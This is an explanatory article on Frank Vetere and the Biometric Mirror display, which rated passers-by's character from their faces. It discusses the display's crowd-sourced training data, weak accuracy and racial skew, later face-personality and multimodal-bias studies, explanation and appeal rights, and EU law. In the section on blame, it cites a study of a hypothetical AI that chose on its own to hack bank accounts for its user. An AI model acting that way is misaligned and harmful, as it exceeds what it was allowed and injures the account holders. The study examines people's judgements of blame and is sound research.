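# Frank Vetere on AI that judges people from their faces: the Biometric Mirror commentary

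## Who Frank Vetere is and what was published about Biometric Mirror

Frank Vetere is a professor at the University of Melbourne who works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers around them. In July 2018 he and a colleague, Niels Wouters, published an article for general readers about Biometric Mirror, an interactive display their team had set up on campus. The display took a photo of a willing passer-by and rated the person on traits such as aggressiveness, responsibility and "weirdness". It then showed a closing screen telling the person to imagine that an employer or the police, for example, had the rating.

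Wouters and Vetere warned that artificial intelligence (AI) can judge people from their faces on weak evidence, and that an organisation can use such a judgement to make a decision that the person affected has no good way to contest. They also thought that the public urgently needed to be part of the debate.

### Vetere's career

According to the University of Melbourne's *Professor Frank Vetere* page, Vetere earned a science degree and a doctorate at the university, and worked as a schoolteacher and then a user experience engineer before joining its staff. He was a founding member of the university's human-computer interaction group and later led it. From 2019 to 2025 he was Deputy Dean (Engagement) of the engineering and IT faculty. He is now Pro Vice-Chancellor, Global, a post covering international strategy and partnerships.

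In 2018 he directed the Microsoft Research Centre for Social Natural User Interfaces, or SocialNUI, where Biometric Mirror began. A natural user interface is one that people operate by voice, gesture, gaze, movement or touch. Marlow (2013), in *Australia becomes home to ground-breaking research centre*, announced the centre on Microsoft's behalf as an $8 million, three-year partnership between the company, the university and the state government of Victoria. Ibrahim (2013), in *Microsoft invests in $8m Melbourne research centre*, named Vetere as its director from the start. (The university's page dates the directorship from 2004, which looks like a slip, since the centre opened in December 2013.)

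People controlled Biometric Mirror with gestures in front of a Microsoft Kinect depth sensor, and the team built its rating model with Microsoft's Azure Face and Custom Vision services. Beneath the article in The Conversation, both authors disclosed funding from Microsoft Research and the Victorian Government, and Vetere also disclosed Australian Research Council money. They did not mention in the article that Microsoft software did the rating. The funding does not seem to have softened their argument, which is as hard on industry as on government.

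In 2018 Vetere was writing about the lack of explanation and recourse in AI, and his research afterwards moved closer to that subject. His University of Melbourne research profile, *Prof Frank Vetere*, lists a 2019 grant for work on explainable AI, meaning methods that give people an understandable reason for a model's output. It also lists a 2023 paper on explanations that people can act on and two papers from 2025. One is on whom people hold responsible when everyday AI systems are involved, and the other is on algorithmic recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision from an automated system.

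### What the display did

*Biometric Mirror*, the conference paper by Wouters, Kelly and colleagues that followed in 2019, describes a session step by step. The screen stood in a public space beside a campus library for 50 days. Passers-by were asked on the screen whether they wanted to see what computers knew about them, and they raised a hand to consent to a single photo. The screen first showed age and gender. If users consented again, it showed twelve more attributes, one every three seconds, including ethnicity, attractiveness, kindness and emotional stability, each with a figure for the model's confidence. The model had learned to assign these values from ratings that members of the public had given to photographs of other people. The closing screen presented the speculative scenario, a consequence for the user to imagine. For example, someone rated highly introverted might read that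 recruitment agencies had received the data and now excluded them from all management positions. Covering the eyes or walking away ended the session and brought up a debriefing text.

Biometric Mirror used facial analysis, meaning software that infers attributes such as age, emotion or personality from a face. It did not use facial recognition, which establishes who someone is, usually by matching a face against stored photos. Journalists often confused the two. The Washington Times (2018) called the display "a facial recognition program" and mentioned it alongside a test in which Amazon's Rekognition software had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to criminal suspects. New Atlas used the same label in its headline, *Biometric Mirror starkly demonstrates how facial recognition systems amplify human bias*. Two years later the University of Melbourne also used the term in *Biometric Mirror’s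 new technology temple in the Netherlands*, a notice about a new version of the work in Amsterdam.

The mix-up matters because a wrong match can be checked against who the person really is, but a judgement of character can't be checked in the same way. The 28 legislators could show that they were not the people in the police photos, but no comparable record exists of how weird or responsible somebody is. Wouters and Vetere also mixed the two kinds of software. Their examples include police searches of driver's licence photos, which are recognition, and shopping centres that study customers' features to target advertising, which is analysis.

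The display estimated what observers would think a person is like from a photo, not what the person is actually like. Wouters and Vetere wrote that the system "only calculates the estimated public perception of personality traits". The university was less careful in its press release, which opened by announcing a system that could "detect and display people's personality traits" and included the correction only near the end, in a quotation from Wouters.

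### The article of July 2018

The article came out in two places on 23 July 2018, the day before the display opened to the public. The university's magazine, Pursuit (2018), published it as *Holding a black mirror up to artificial intelligence*. The Conversation, a news site on which academics write for general readers, published a nearly identical text under a headline beginning *AI scans your data to assess your character* (Wouters and Vetere, 2018).

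Wouters and Vetere begin with *Minority Report*, the 2002 film in which police act on murders foreseen by three psychics, the "precogs", while dissenting visions that might clear a suspect quietly disappear. They use the film to ask what happens if an algorithm's results are false or doubtful and the consequences are irreversible. They write that companies and governments already analyse large linked collections of personal data, typically with "black box" algorithms, which hide the reasons for their outputs from the people affected. Someone harmed by a decision therefore cannot easily tell whether the data was wrong or improperly collected, and has little to base an appeal on. They name two responses, explainable AI and interfaces that show the assumptions built into a system. They present Biometric Mirror as a way to provoke debate about this problem, as well as privacy, mass surveillance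 and the limits of AI, and say it is not a psychological test.

This argument also involves automated decision-making, which is the use of a computer's output to decide, or largely decide, what happens to a person. Wouters and Vetere also write of "algorithmic bias", a broad term. Biometric Mirror shows one kind, dataset bias, in which a model's outputs reproduce a skew in the examples or labels it learned from.

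The film fits the argument more loosely than the opening suggests, because its predictions come from psychics. Wouters and Vetere acknowledge this in both versions of the article, yet in The Conversation they conclude that the film shows predictions "made by AI" to be unreliable. The Pursuit version says only "predictions". A story about fallible psychics is poor evidence about software. The discarded reports are a better parallel, since a suspect cannot appeal to a disagreement that nobody has disclosed, and Wouters and Vetere make much the same point about black boxes. They retell that part of the plot but draw their explicit lesson from the unreliable predictions.

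### The article as part of the study

The fullest account of the project is *Biometric Mirror* (Wouters, Kelly and colleagues, 2019), a paper by eight authors published at the Designing Interactive Systems conference in San Diego in June 2019. Wouters is the first author and Vetere the last. The title appears in two versions. A Hamburg repository entry has the subtitle "exploring values and attitudes towards facial analysis and automated decision-making", which matches the paper itself, while a Lancaster entry has "Exploring Ethical Opinions" instead. Both entries have the same authors and the same opening to the abstract, so they should count as one publication.

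The paper shows that the article was also part of the team's plan to reduce the study's risks. Before the launch, the team ran a two-week pilot among research staff, two of whom raised ethical concerns. Wouters and colleagues attributed these concerns to the lack of a public source explaining the study. Their risk assessment then identified two dangers. Being misjudged might harm users, especially those who had suffered from misjudgement before, and others might think the researchers endorsed the categories on the screen, and so the prejudices behind them. The team decided that telling the public about the project early would help with both, and the plan included an article for "two local mainstream media outlets", timed for launch day. The paper cites the Pursuit article here but misdates it to 2019.

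As part of the plan, university officials also prepared "holding statements", ready-made answers to criticism that they could release if needed. The application to the university's human research ethics committee, which approved the study, set out the communication strategy.

None of this makes the article insincere, but it does mean that the article also served to reassure people about an experiment its authors were about to run. That may help explain why so much of it is about what Biometric Mirror is for and what nobody should conclude from its ratings.

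Wouters and colleagues later judged that the publicity had set the right tone, lowered the risk of a backlash, prompted other media to take up the subject, and brought in visitors from outside the university. The university never had to issue a holding statement, but that is weak evidence that the article helped, since nobody can know how people would have reacted without it. Despite the article, some overseas outlets left out the project's ethical purpose and reported only that researchers had built an algorithm to read personality from a photo.

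The publicity also made it harder to get the natural reactions the team wanted. The team had kept the opening screens vague so that the display would resemble a real surveillance system. Wouters told Digital Trends' *Judgmental A.I. mirror rates how trustworthy you are based on your looks* that the system was at first "quite secretive about what to expect". Anyone who had read the article already knew what to expect and that the ratings were suspect. Some of the people the researchers interviewed came from outside the university community, and the publicity had probably reached at least a few of them first.

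### Which words are Vetere's

Wouters led the project and was the main person to speak publicly about it. The University of Melbourne's press release, *Biometric Mirror highlights flaws in artificial intelligence*, names him as leader and quotes nobody else. Some of his quotations are almost word for word the same as passages in the joint article. "Our study aims to provoke challenging questions about the boundaries of AI" appears in the release as a quotation from Wouters and in the article as the view of two authors. It is fair to attribute that sentence to Vetere, because he put his name to the article, but not the rest of what Wouters told the press office, such as the remark that AI is "a slippery slope".

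The University of Melbourne's project page, *Biometric Mirror*, lists Vetere second in a team of eleven that also included the science-fiction artist Lucy McRae. Its media section has sixteen items from July to October 2018, from outlets including the ABC, Triple J, BuzzFeed, the BBC and the Sydney Morning Herald. Vetere is named beside two of them, both of which are his article with Wouters. The Washington Times, New Atlas, Digital Trends and Computerworld all quoted Wouters but not Vetere. McRae and Wouters made the 2020 Amsterdam version.

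Vetere was used to speaking to reporters. When SocialNUI opened, he told CIO Australia that his centre would do for natural interfaces what Facebook had done for graphical ones (*Microsoft Kinect research centre opens in Melbourne*). A 2018 broadcast may include a remark by him about Biometric Mirror, but his known public commentary on AI that judges faces is essentially the one co-written article, and the 2019 paper is its scholarly counterpart.

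Attributing Wouters's press comments to Vetere could misrepresent Vetere's views. Wouters told New Atlas that "the algorithm works flawlessly" and that the fault lay in the subjective data behind it. He made much the same point to Computerworld. The joint article contains no such claim. In the 2019 paper, which both men co-authored, they report that most of the model's predictions "turned out to be close to random", which is hard to reconcile with Wouters's claim.

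## How Biometric Mirror turned a face into a character rating

The ratings on the screen came from the *10k US Adult Faces Database*, which Bainbridge, Isola and Oliva put together for a study of memory. It contains 10,168 pictures of faces, with extra measurements for 2,222 of them. The measurements include how memorable each face is, where its features lie, and what strangers thought the person was like, but they include no personality test of anyone pictured. Access is for research only, which is at odds with recruitment companies' later interest in the Melbourne algorithm.

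### From strangers' opinions to a model

According to Wouters and colleagues, 1,274 people rated the 2,222 photos on scales from 1 to 10, and each person rated 26.24 photos on average. That makes about 33,430 judgements, or 15 per photo. MOD., an Adelaide museum that later showed Biometric Mirror, said in an exhibit text that "over 33,000" people judged the faces, but it seems to have counted judgements as people.

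The crowd was less broad than the total of 1,274 raters suggests. The standard deviation, a measure of how much raters differed in the number of photos they judged, was 68.04, more than twice the average, so a few people must have rated a great many photos. Together, the average and standard deviation imply that a typical judgement came from someone who had rated about 200 photos. What Wouters and Vetere called "public perception" therefore depended heavily on a small group of people who rated many photos.

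Some of the attributes had few photos at each point on the ten-point scale, so the team collapsed the scores to three levels, low, average and high. They do not give the cut-off points. They then trained the model. Of the two Microsoft services they used, Azure Face is a ready-made tool for finding and analysing faces, and Custom Vision lets customers train an image classifier on pictures they have labelled. Training adjusts the software's internal settings to bring its answers as close to the labels as it can. The article in The Conversation describes the system, a little loosely, as comparing a new photo with the rated ones. The model applied patterns it had already extracted from the rated photos.

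Of the 14 attributes on the screen, the team chose 11 to provoke people and to make them suspicious of the analysis: emotion, kindness, happiness, commonness, responsibility, attractiveness, sociability, introversion, aggressiveness, weirdness and emotional stability. (The database has "emotional instability", which the team thought might hurt people.)

Biometric Mirror showed a confidence value next to each attribute. In a classifier like this one, this value measures how strongly the model favours one label over the others, and the label only reflects what raters thought. Someone who saw low kindness with 80% confidence might wrongly conclude that they were 80% likely to be unkind. The team also based the closing scenario on the trait with the highest confidence, but they do not report whether high-confidence predictions were right more often.

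### Who was in the photographs

The database divides people into five racial groups. The percentages Wouters and colleagues give correspond to whole numbers among the 2,222 rated photos. The last column below shows how many examples of each level the model would have had from each group if the group's photos were split evenly among low, average and high.

| Group | Share of photos | Number of photos | Examples per level, if even |
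| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caucasian | 82.67% | 1,837 | 612 |
| African | 9.95% | 221 | 74 |
| Hispanic | 3.24% | 72 | 24 |
| Asian | 3.06% | 68 | 23 |
| Middle Eastern | 1.08% | 24 | 8 |

The model had only eight examples from which to learn what raters see as an aggressive or a kind Middle Eastern face, so it had to rely mostly on patterns from white faces. Failure on such a small group would also be hard to see in the overall results, because getting all 24 of those faces wrong would lower accuracy by only about one percentage point. A program that answered "Caucasian" every time would be right about race in 82.67% of these photos. On campus, the display's mistakes about race were "not entirely uncommon", and Wouters and colleagues attributed them to the large white majority in the data.

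Dataset bias can also come from the labels. If raters tended to find a certain kind of face aggressive, the model would learn to label such faces aggressive. Adding more photos of those faces would not help if similar raters judged them, because the model would learn the same prejudice more reliably. The team understood this and left the labels as they were, including a gender label with only two options, "in order to surface the harmful issues created by them".

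### How close to random was it?

Wouters and colleagues tested the model with k-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the data into several parts, training on all but one, checking the predictions on the part left out, and repeating this for each part. They report a precision of 58.7% and a recall of 53.3%. For the label "high", precision is the share of the model's "high" answers that match the raters' label, and recall is the share of photos the raters labelled "high" that the model also labels "high".

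The team's verdict of "close to random" is harsher than these numbers alone justify. Random guessing among three equally common levels would score 33% on both measures. But some levels may well have been more common than others, because averages of many people's ratings tend to cluster in the middle, and the paper gives no breakdown. If 55% of the photos counted as average, a program that answered "average" for everybody would be right 55% of the time, and Biometric Mirror's scores would be unimpressive.

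Whether 53.3% is better than chance also depends on how the team combined its results. If they calculated recall for each level and took the mean, a program that always answers "average" would score 100% on one level and zero on the other two. Its mean would be 33% however the photos were distributed, so 53.3% would be clearly better than chance. The team does not explain how it did the averaging or how the 14 attributes entered into it. It may have had 50% in mind, the chance level for a question with two possible answers. "Weak" would have been a safer description than "close to random".

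The exhibit text at MOD. overstates how well the algorithm reflects public perception. It warns that the result may be wrong about the person, but calls the algorithm "accurate and correct" as a display of what the public perceives. The model's precision was 58.7%, so it often failed to reproduce even the raters' opinions.

### Wrong about the raters, or wrong about the person

Precision and recall here measure only whether the model agreed with the raters. The raters may have been wrong about the people in the photos, and the team had no information about those people to check the ratings against.

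Correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. To see how the two errors combine, suppose the model's output correlates 0.6 with raters' impressions, and those impressions correlate 0.1 with the trait itself. If the output has no other connection to the trait, its correlation with the trait is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so the output accounts for less than 0.4% of the variation in the trait.

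Suppose the team collected millions more ratings and the model learned to predict impressions perfectly. The correlation between its predictions and those impressions would rise from 0.6 to 1, and its correlation with the trait would rise to 0.1, which accounts for 1% of the variation in the trait. More ratings of the same kind couldn't raise it further, because they would add no information about the people being rated.

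Wouters missed this distinction in the University of Melbourne press release, where he attributed the system's inaccuracy to a "relatively small and crowd-sourced dataset". A larger dataset probably would have improved its predictions of impressions. For *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (2022), Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues collected just over a million ratings of about 1,000 faces on 34 attributes, with at least 30 people judging each face on each attribute. For most attributes, their model accounted for between half and almost four-fifths of the variation in average ratings of faces not used in its training. Its predictions improved with more faces and more raters for nearly every attribute.

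The faces in that study were computer-generated, so the ratings could not be checked against real people's characters. The model could still predict how trustworthy or religious the faces would look to others. Peterson and colleagues stress that such impressions have "no necessary correspondence" to what real people are like and reflect stereotypes the raters share. Even with a million ratings, the model fell further short of the achievable accuracy when predicting how "Black" a face looked than it did for most attributes. The researchers suspect that their set contained too few Black faces.

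### Do faces predict careers?

A model can also learn from how people describe themselves, rather than from strangers' impressions. Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, used an algorithm that other researchers had trained on photos people submitted of themselves and their answers to a personality questionnaire. The first version used data from 12,447 volunteers, and the current one uses data from 128,453. The questionnaire covered the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

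In a validation sample, the algorithm's scores correlated between 0.14 and 0.36 with people's own answers, depending on the trait, which means they explained 2% to 13% of the variation. These correlations are modest, but co-workers and other peers do only somewhat better, at 0.30 to 0.41. The results suggest that a photo carries some information about personality. They give little support to Biometric Mirror's ratings, though, because its model was trained on strangers' opinions.

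Guenzel and colleagues then applied the algorithm to the LinkedIn photos of 96,909 people who earned MBAs from 110 American schools between 2000 and 2023. For each outcome, such as pay, they found the weighting of the five traits that best predicted it and compared the top fifth of people on that weighting with the bottom fifth. They call the top fifth's personalities "desirable", but here the word means only that the combination of traits goes with a better outcome.

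The pay gap between the top and bottom fifths in the first job after the degree was 8.4% for men and 11.8% for women. It shrank to 4.3% and 4.7% once the researchers controlled for race, age, attractiveness, features of the photo and the school attended. With the same controls, the pay gap between Black and white graduates was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women. The scores also predicted how long people stayed in their first job. Among students at several leading schools, controlling for grades and test scores barely changed the link between the algorithm's scores and pay, so the algorithm does not seem to have been detecting academic ability.

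Even with differences of this size between large groups, the scores can be very poor predictors for individuals. On their own, the five scores accounted for 0.1% of the variation in the rank of the business schools men attended, and 1.2% for women. If the scores and ranks followed bell curves, someone using the scores to guess which of two men went to the better-ranked school would be right about 51% of the time, and between 53% and 54% of the time for two women. Guenzel and colleagues accept that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained, but reply that employers already use other weak predictors, such as the rank of a candidate's school. That is a fair point about what employers do, but it offers little reassurance to a candidate ruled out by a face score.

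Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* compared the study to the discredited practice of reading character from the skull. It correctly objected that none of the graduates had taken a personality test to check the scores, and that their pay was an estimate. The data company Revelio Labs had estimated pay from details such as job title, employer, location and experience, so the study could not detect when one person earned more than another in the same position.

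The earlier validation partly answers the complaint about personality tests, though it involved volunteers rather than MBA graduates. The researchers also had two photos of each of 273 graduates, taken eight years apart on average, and the algorithm gave fairly similar scores to both. The scores are therefore unlikely to be mostly noise, but they may be similar only because people's looks, such as a stern expression, stayed similar over those years.

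Gizmodo also said the researchers had written that nobody should use the technique to screen job applicants. Their position in 2025 was less clear. They wrote that the paper did not advocate such screening and called inferring personality from faces "statistical discrimination in its most fundamental form", but their abstract described the scores as "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes". In a revised version, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) dropped that phrase from the abstract and warned instead about the method's growing use in industry screening.

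### Character, or other people's reactions?

If the link between faces and careers is real, it could exist because faces reveal character or because employers treat people differently according to their faces. Guenzel and colleagues suggest that genes and hormones may shape both face and personality. They also describe how others treat a person according to their looks, and the person then develops the personality others expect. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, how people choose to present themselves in a photo may also reflect their traits.

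Employers' preferences could produce the same results even if personality had no effect on pay. If employers favour people who look confident, and the algorithm has learned to detect a confident look, its scores will predict pay even if those people are no more confident than anyone else. Controlling for attractiveness solves only part of this problem. In the ratings that Peterson and colleagues collected, how smart a face looked had almost no correlation with how attractive it looked (0.01), so the control might not remove the effect of a preference for smart-looking faces. But earlier studies found the two impressions much more closely related, and the inclusion of children's faces explains some of the difference.

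Employers cannot account for all the results, because they had no part in the correlations between the algorithm's scores and people's questionnaire answers, and they do not mark the GMAT, the standardised admissions test for business schools. Among 414 women at leading schools, those whose photos scored higher for extraversion tended to do worse on the GMAT's quantitative section, with a correlation of −0.30. The scores could therefore contain information beyond how others react to a face. But this correlation was not adjusted for race or background, and most of the correlations with grades and test scores were close to zero.

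The 2026 version reports that people tend to enter occupations that value the traits scored from their photos, and earn more when the two match. Real differences in personality would produce this pattern, but so would employers hiring salespeople because they look outgoing. Sending employers identical applications with different photos would measure how much they react to faces. A separate test could compare the scores with behaviour that nobody had judged by appearance. Until researchers do both, the career data support the claim that some information in a photo predicts success, but not the much stronger claim that a face reveals character.

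### After Azure

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the Azure Face features meant to infer emotional states, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost access on 21 June, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. The company said that experts did not agree on a definition of emotions, and that the link between expression and feeling did not hold across regions and demographic groups. It also warned that customers could use the predictions to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. It made an exception for accessibility tools, such as an app that describes the surroundings to people with impaired vision (Fortune, 2022).

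Microsoft's withdrawal covered age, gender and emotion, three of the attributes Biometric Mirror displayed. The paper is unclear about whether these came from Azure Face or the team's own model. The withdrawal did not cover ratings such as kindness and weirdness, for which the team had supplied its own labels. A company with a set of rated photos could still train a model to imitate the raters.

Today a system like Biometric Mirror may not even need rated photos. Multimodal large language models, general-purpose systems that accept images as well as text, will answer questions about a pictured person without special training. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) found that such models overrate attractiveness, and suggests that any agreement with human ratings comes from the words people have historically attached to similar faces. That body of human opinion is much larger and harder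 to trace than a set of raters' scores, and a model that absorbs it can still be wrong about the person.

*Melange* (2026) tested 23 openly available models on 12,640 scenarios designed to reveal bias. The models were less fair when they saw people in pictures than when they read about them. They identified the relevant demographic attributes 90% to 95% of the time, so misidentification was not the reason. About three-quarters of their biased answers matched the human stereotype. The largest model had 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial systems.

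In the *CSR-Bench* (2026) tests, many models were more willing to make a judgement when they had an image, even an irrelevant one, which may be one reason pictures make things worse. A few models did not change or became slightly more cautious, so training may be able to fix the problem. The models also generally handled bias about people's traits worse than bias about behaviour.

Personality judgements may be more stable than some others. For *StylisticBias* (2026), researchers generated 500 faces and made 50 versions of each, changing one visible feature at a time. A few cues caused most of the bias. Judgements tied to appearance, such as whether someone is poor, shifted the most, while personality judgements stayed comparatively stable. This doesn't show that the personality judgements were accurate, since stereotypes can also be stable.

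Researchers also continue to build systems specifically for this task. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) presents one that assigns people a Myers-Briggs personality type using only their faces. Its stated purpose is to help robots and similar agents decide how to approach someone they have just met. The paper acknowledges that it predicts "apparent" personality from noisy, subjective labels. *Perception or Prejudice* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks for apparent personality compare a model's scores with numerical labels but cannot examine why the model gave those scores. A model can do well on such a benchmark by learning the observers' prejudices.

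## When a rating becomes a decision: explanation, appeal and regulation

A bad rating does little harm until somebody acts on it. Wouters and Vetere argue that the person affected then struggles to appeal, because a black-box system hides both the data and the reasons for the decision. This opacity also makes bias hard to correct "even if the underlying data is accurate", so correcting the records would not be enough.

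A legal right to correct personal data would not change a user's rating in Biometric Mirror. The photo does show the user, and the database accurately records what the raters thought, so there is no error to correct in either.

Human decisions are opaque too, since an interviewer who dislikes a candidate's face seldom writes that down. But that interviewer's prejudice affects only one job, while a rating that many employers buy from the same supplier could keep her from being hired by any of them. The article does not make this comparison, though it raises a similar concern about linked data.

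### Different mistakes need different appeals

The article's hypothetical cases involve quite different errors. A traffic camera wrongly detects speeding, and a surveillance camera "mistakes a handshake for a drug deal". Both misread an event, and other evidence of the event usually exists. The driver can ask for the camera's calibration record, and a human can watch the footage of the handshake. The driver most needs time, because in the example the camera automatically triggers the loss of a licence. The authority could delay the penalty until someone has heard the appeal, without explaining any algorithm.

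A face recognition system can mistake someone for a wanted criminal they resemble. Fingerprints, documents or an alibi can correct the mistake, provided the police disclose that a face match led them to the suspect. If they don't, the suspect may not know to challenge the match.

A university applicant whom an algorithm wrongly rejects cannot use footage or a fingerprint to prove she deserves a place. She needs to see the admission criteria and her results on each of them, and to be reassessed by someone who can overrule the algorithm. She may also want to argue that the criteria are bad, and for that she needs evidence about whether they predict success on the course. Face ratings are closest to this case but harder to contest, because the applicant can at least point to her grades.

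### The introverted applicant

Biometric Mirror had twelve speculative scenarios. In one, health professionals urged users with a high rating for weirdness to get counselling. Another, in which recruitment agencies kept introverts out of management, was plausible. Wouters and colleagues report that two local recruitment companies and one overseas approached them during the study. One of the local companies wanted to build the algorithm into its hiring process, but the team declined because the algorithm was unreliable.

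Suppose an agency did use it, and sent the applicant an ordinary rejection letter. To appeal properly, she would need to know:

- that a face rating existed and contributed to the rejection;
- which photo the agency used and where it came from;
- what the rating was, and that it estimates strangers' impressions;
- what rule turned "high introversion" into exclusion, and whether a person could override it;
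- what evidence the agency had that the rating detects introversion, and that introverts manage badly;
- who produced the rating, who made the decision, and which of them can change it.

The exclusion depends on several claims, any of which could be false. Raters might not see her face as introverted, she might not be introverted, or introversion might not make someone a worse manager. If the letter gave "high introversion" as the reason, she would be tempted to argue about her personality, when her best objection might be that introverts can manage people well.

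### Explanations that tell people what to do

Tim Miller, a Melbourne colleague, was already leading a research programme on explainable AI, one of the article's two remedies. The other, an interface that discloses the AI's assumptions, could have been a simple way to help the applicant. A line under the rating could state that it came from strangers' guesses about photographs and that nobody in the photographs took a personality test. Biometric Mirror had no such line, so it demonstrated the problem without testing this remedy. The team deliberately built in the lack of transparency it was criticising, and put its explanations of the attributes on a web page whose address appeared on every screen.

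Vetere later worked with Miller on explanations. Their starting point was the counterfactual explanation, which describes how a person's data would have to differ for the decision to change. A lender might tell an applicant with an income of $48,000 that $51,000 would have been enough. If *x* is the applicant's data, *f* is the model and *y′* is the decision the applicant wants, a standard method searches for altered data *c* that minimises

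loss(*f*(*c*), *y′*) + distance(*x*, *c*).

The first term is small when the model gives *c* the wanted decision. The second keeps *c* close to the applicant's real situation.

This doesn't tell the applicant how to get the different outcome. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) proposed adding the actions that lead from *x* to *c*. They treat finding those actions as a planning problem in which each action has a cost and may fail. They call the result a directive explanation, which can be specific ("pay off your car loan") or generic ("reduce your total debt").

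In their experiment, 54 people recruited online ranked three explanations for each of 15 loan decisions. They ranked the specific directive first about 50% of the time, the generic one 26% and the plain counterfactual 24%. Random choice would have given each about a third. Preferences also depended on the case, social factors and whether the advice seemed feasible. The participants played loan officers choosing what to tell a customer, so the result is weaker evidence about what a rejected customer would find useful. The 2023 journal version added a second subject, employee satisfaction, and again found a preference for directives.

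Researchers often call an explanation "actionable" on nothing more than their own intuition. Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, with Vetere again among the authors, tried to replace intuition with a questionnaire, which a journal published in 2025. They count an explanation as actionable if it shows people what they could do to get a different decision. Seven statements ask whether the information:

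1. is clear;
2. helps the person understand the reasons;
3. is relevant to the person's circumstances;
4. is socially appropriate;
5. lets the person correct misunderstandings about their situation;
6. identifies at least one feasible action;
7. breaks actions into steps.

The team recruited 165 people online for two studies, covering loans and predictions that an employee would resign. In one study, people chose the more actionable of two explanations. They favoured directives over counterfactuals, and counterfactuals over prototypes, which show a typical case. In the other, different people rated the same kinds of explanation with the questionnaire.

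The team concluded that the two sets of results align. They align for prototypes, which generally scored worst, but the questionnaire separated directives from counterfactuals much less well. Their ratings differed significantly on only two of the seven statements for loans and only one for resignations. They did not differ significantly in either case on the statement about a feasible action, which is closest to the team's own definition. One participant thought an average person would already know how to improve a credit score, which may be why the extra instructions added little. The team also stresses that it measured perceived actionability, and participants did not have to carry out the advice.

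These papers mostly address a different problem from the one in the 2018 article. Algorithmic recourse helps a person meet the model's criteria, while an appeal lets them challenge the decision. The statement about correcting misunderstandings would help with an appeal, but none of the statements covers whether the reasons for the decision were good.

### Recourse when the input is a face

If a borrower pays off a debt, the model's score improves, and usually so does the borrower's ability to repay. An applicant rated from her face has no equivalent step. She could smile more broadly, change the lighting or take off her glasses, and the software might then rate her as less introverted, but none of this would change how introverted she is or how good a manager she would be.

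Researchers normally exclude features that people cannot or should not have to change. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) gives race and age as examples, and warns that general rules about what people can change may recast structural constraints as personal shortcomings. If a recourse system excluded everything fixed about a face, it could only suggest changes to expression, grooming and camera technique. With a photo, *x* is a grid of pixels, and the smallest change that alters an image classifier's answer can be a pattern too faint for a human to notice, which is a correct counterfactual but useless as advice.

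A directive such as "submit a photo in which you are smiling" could still score well on the questionnaire because it is clear, feasible and easy to break into steps. It would also make the rating look like a reasonable test that the applicant had failed through carelessness.

*Credit where credit is due*, a study by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, gives some reason to take that danger seriously. Researchers asked people to spot errors in credit decisions, some caused by wrong data and others by flaws in the algorithm's logic. Participants liked having more information about how the algorithm worked and felt more confident that they could disagree with it, but they did not reliably get better at finding errors. An overview of the data available to the algorithm made wrong data harder to spot, but it helped people challenge faulty logic more than explanations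 of that logic did.

The researchers suggest that people who read an explanation of an algorithm's logic may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the logic was sound. This is a hypothesis, and it concerns credit files rather than faces. People might be more likely to make this mistake with Biometric Mirror, because the software could follow its logic perfectly and still be wrong about the person. An honest explanation would have to include the fact that nobody had checked the ratings against anyone's actual character.

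### Whom to blame

The applicant also has to decide whom to hold responsible. Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, asked 321 people about the outcomes of decisions that a human and an AI system had made together. The researchers varied whether the participant acted or observed, and whether the outcome was good or bad. Overall, participants tended to give the AI more of the responsibility.

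That tendency has limits. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described an AI that hacked bank accounts for its user. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the hacking, people gave the AI a causal score of 79.5 out of 100 and the user 50.9. When the user had ordered the hacking, people gave the user 82 and the AI 62.2. Adding the developer to the story reduced the responsibility people assigned to the user but not to the AI.

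Hiring is very different from bank theft, but an employer who asks a supplier's software to "find good managers" without mentioning introversion looks more like the user who asked only for money. If people judge the two cases alike, the employer could escape much of the blame for a tool it chose to buy, and an applicant might complain to a supplier that has no power to give her the job.

### What the law reaches in December 2026

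Wouters and Vetere warn about "unrestricted AI" and call for public debate, but they don't propose a specific law or name a regulator. They also don't mention the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had taken effect two months earlier. The GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. When it allows such decisions, people can generally demand human intervention and contest the result.

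The EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted these rights broadly. In 2023 it ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it ruled that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and that providing only a formula is not enough. It added that showing how different data would have changed the result, known as a counterfactual explanation, might be enough. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), writing about AI in credit scoring, point out that explanation methods have technical, social and legal limits. For a face rating, a counterfactual could satisfy the court's test but tell the applicant only how to pose differently.

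The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some uses outright. Since February 2025 it has prohibited:

- inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits.

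The European Commission's guidelines apply the emotion ban to recruitment as well. A recruiter therefore may not use software to infer from a candidate's face that she is nervous, but none of these bans stops the recruiter from using it to infer that she is introverted. The Act's separate ban on social scoring mentions inferred personality characteristics, but it covers evaluation "over a certain period of time", so a single photo probably falls outside it.

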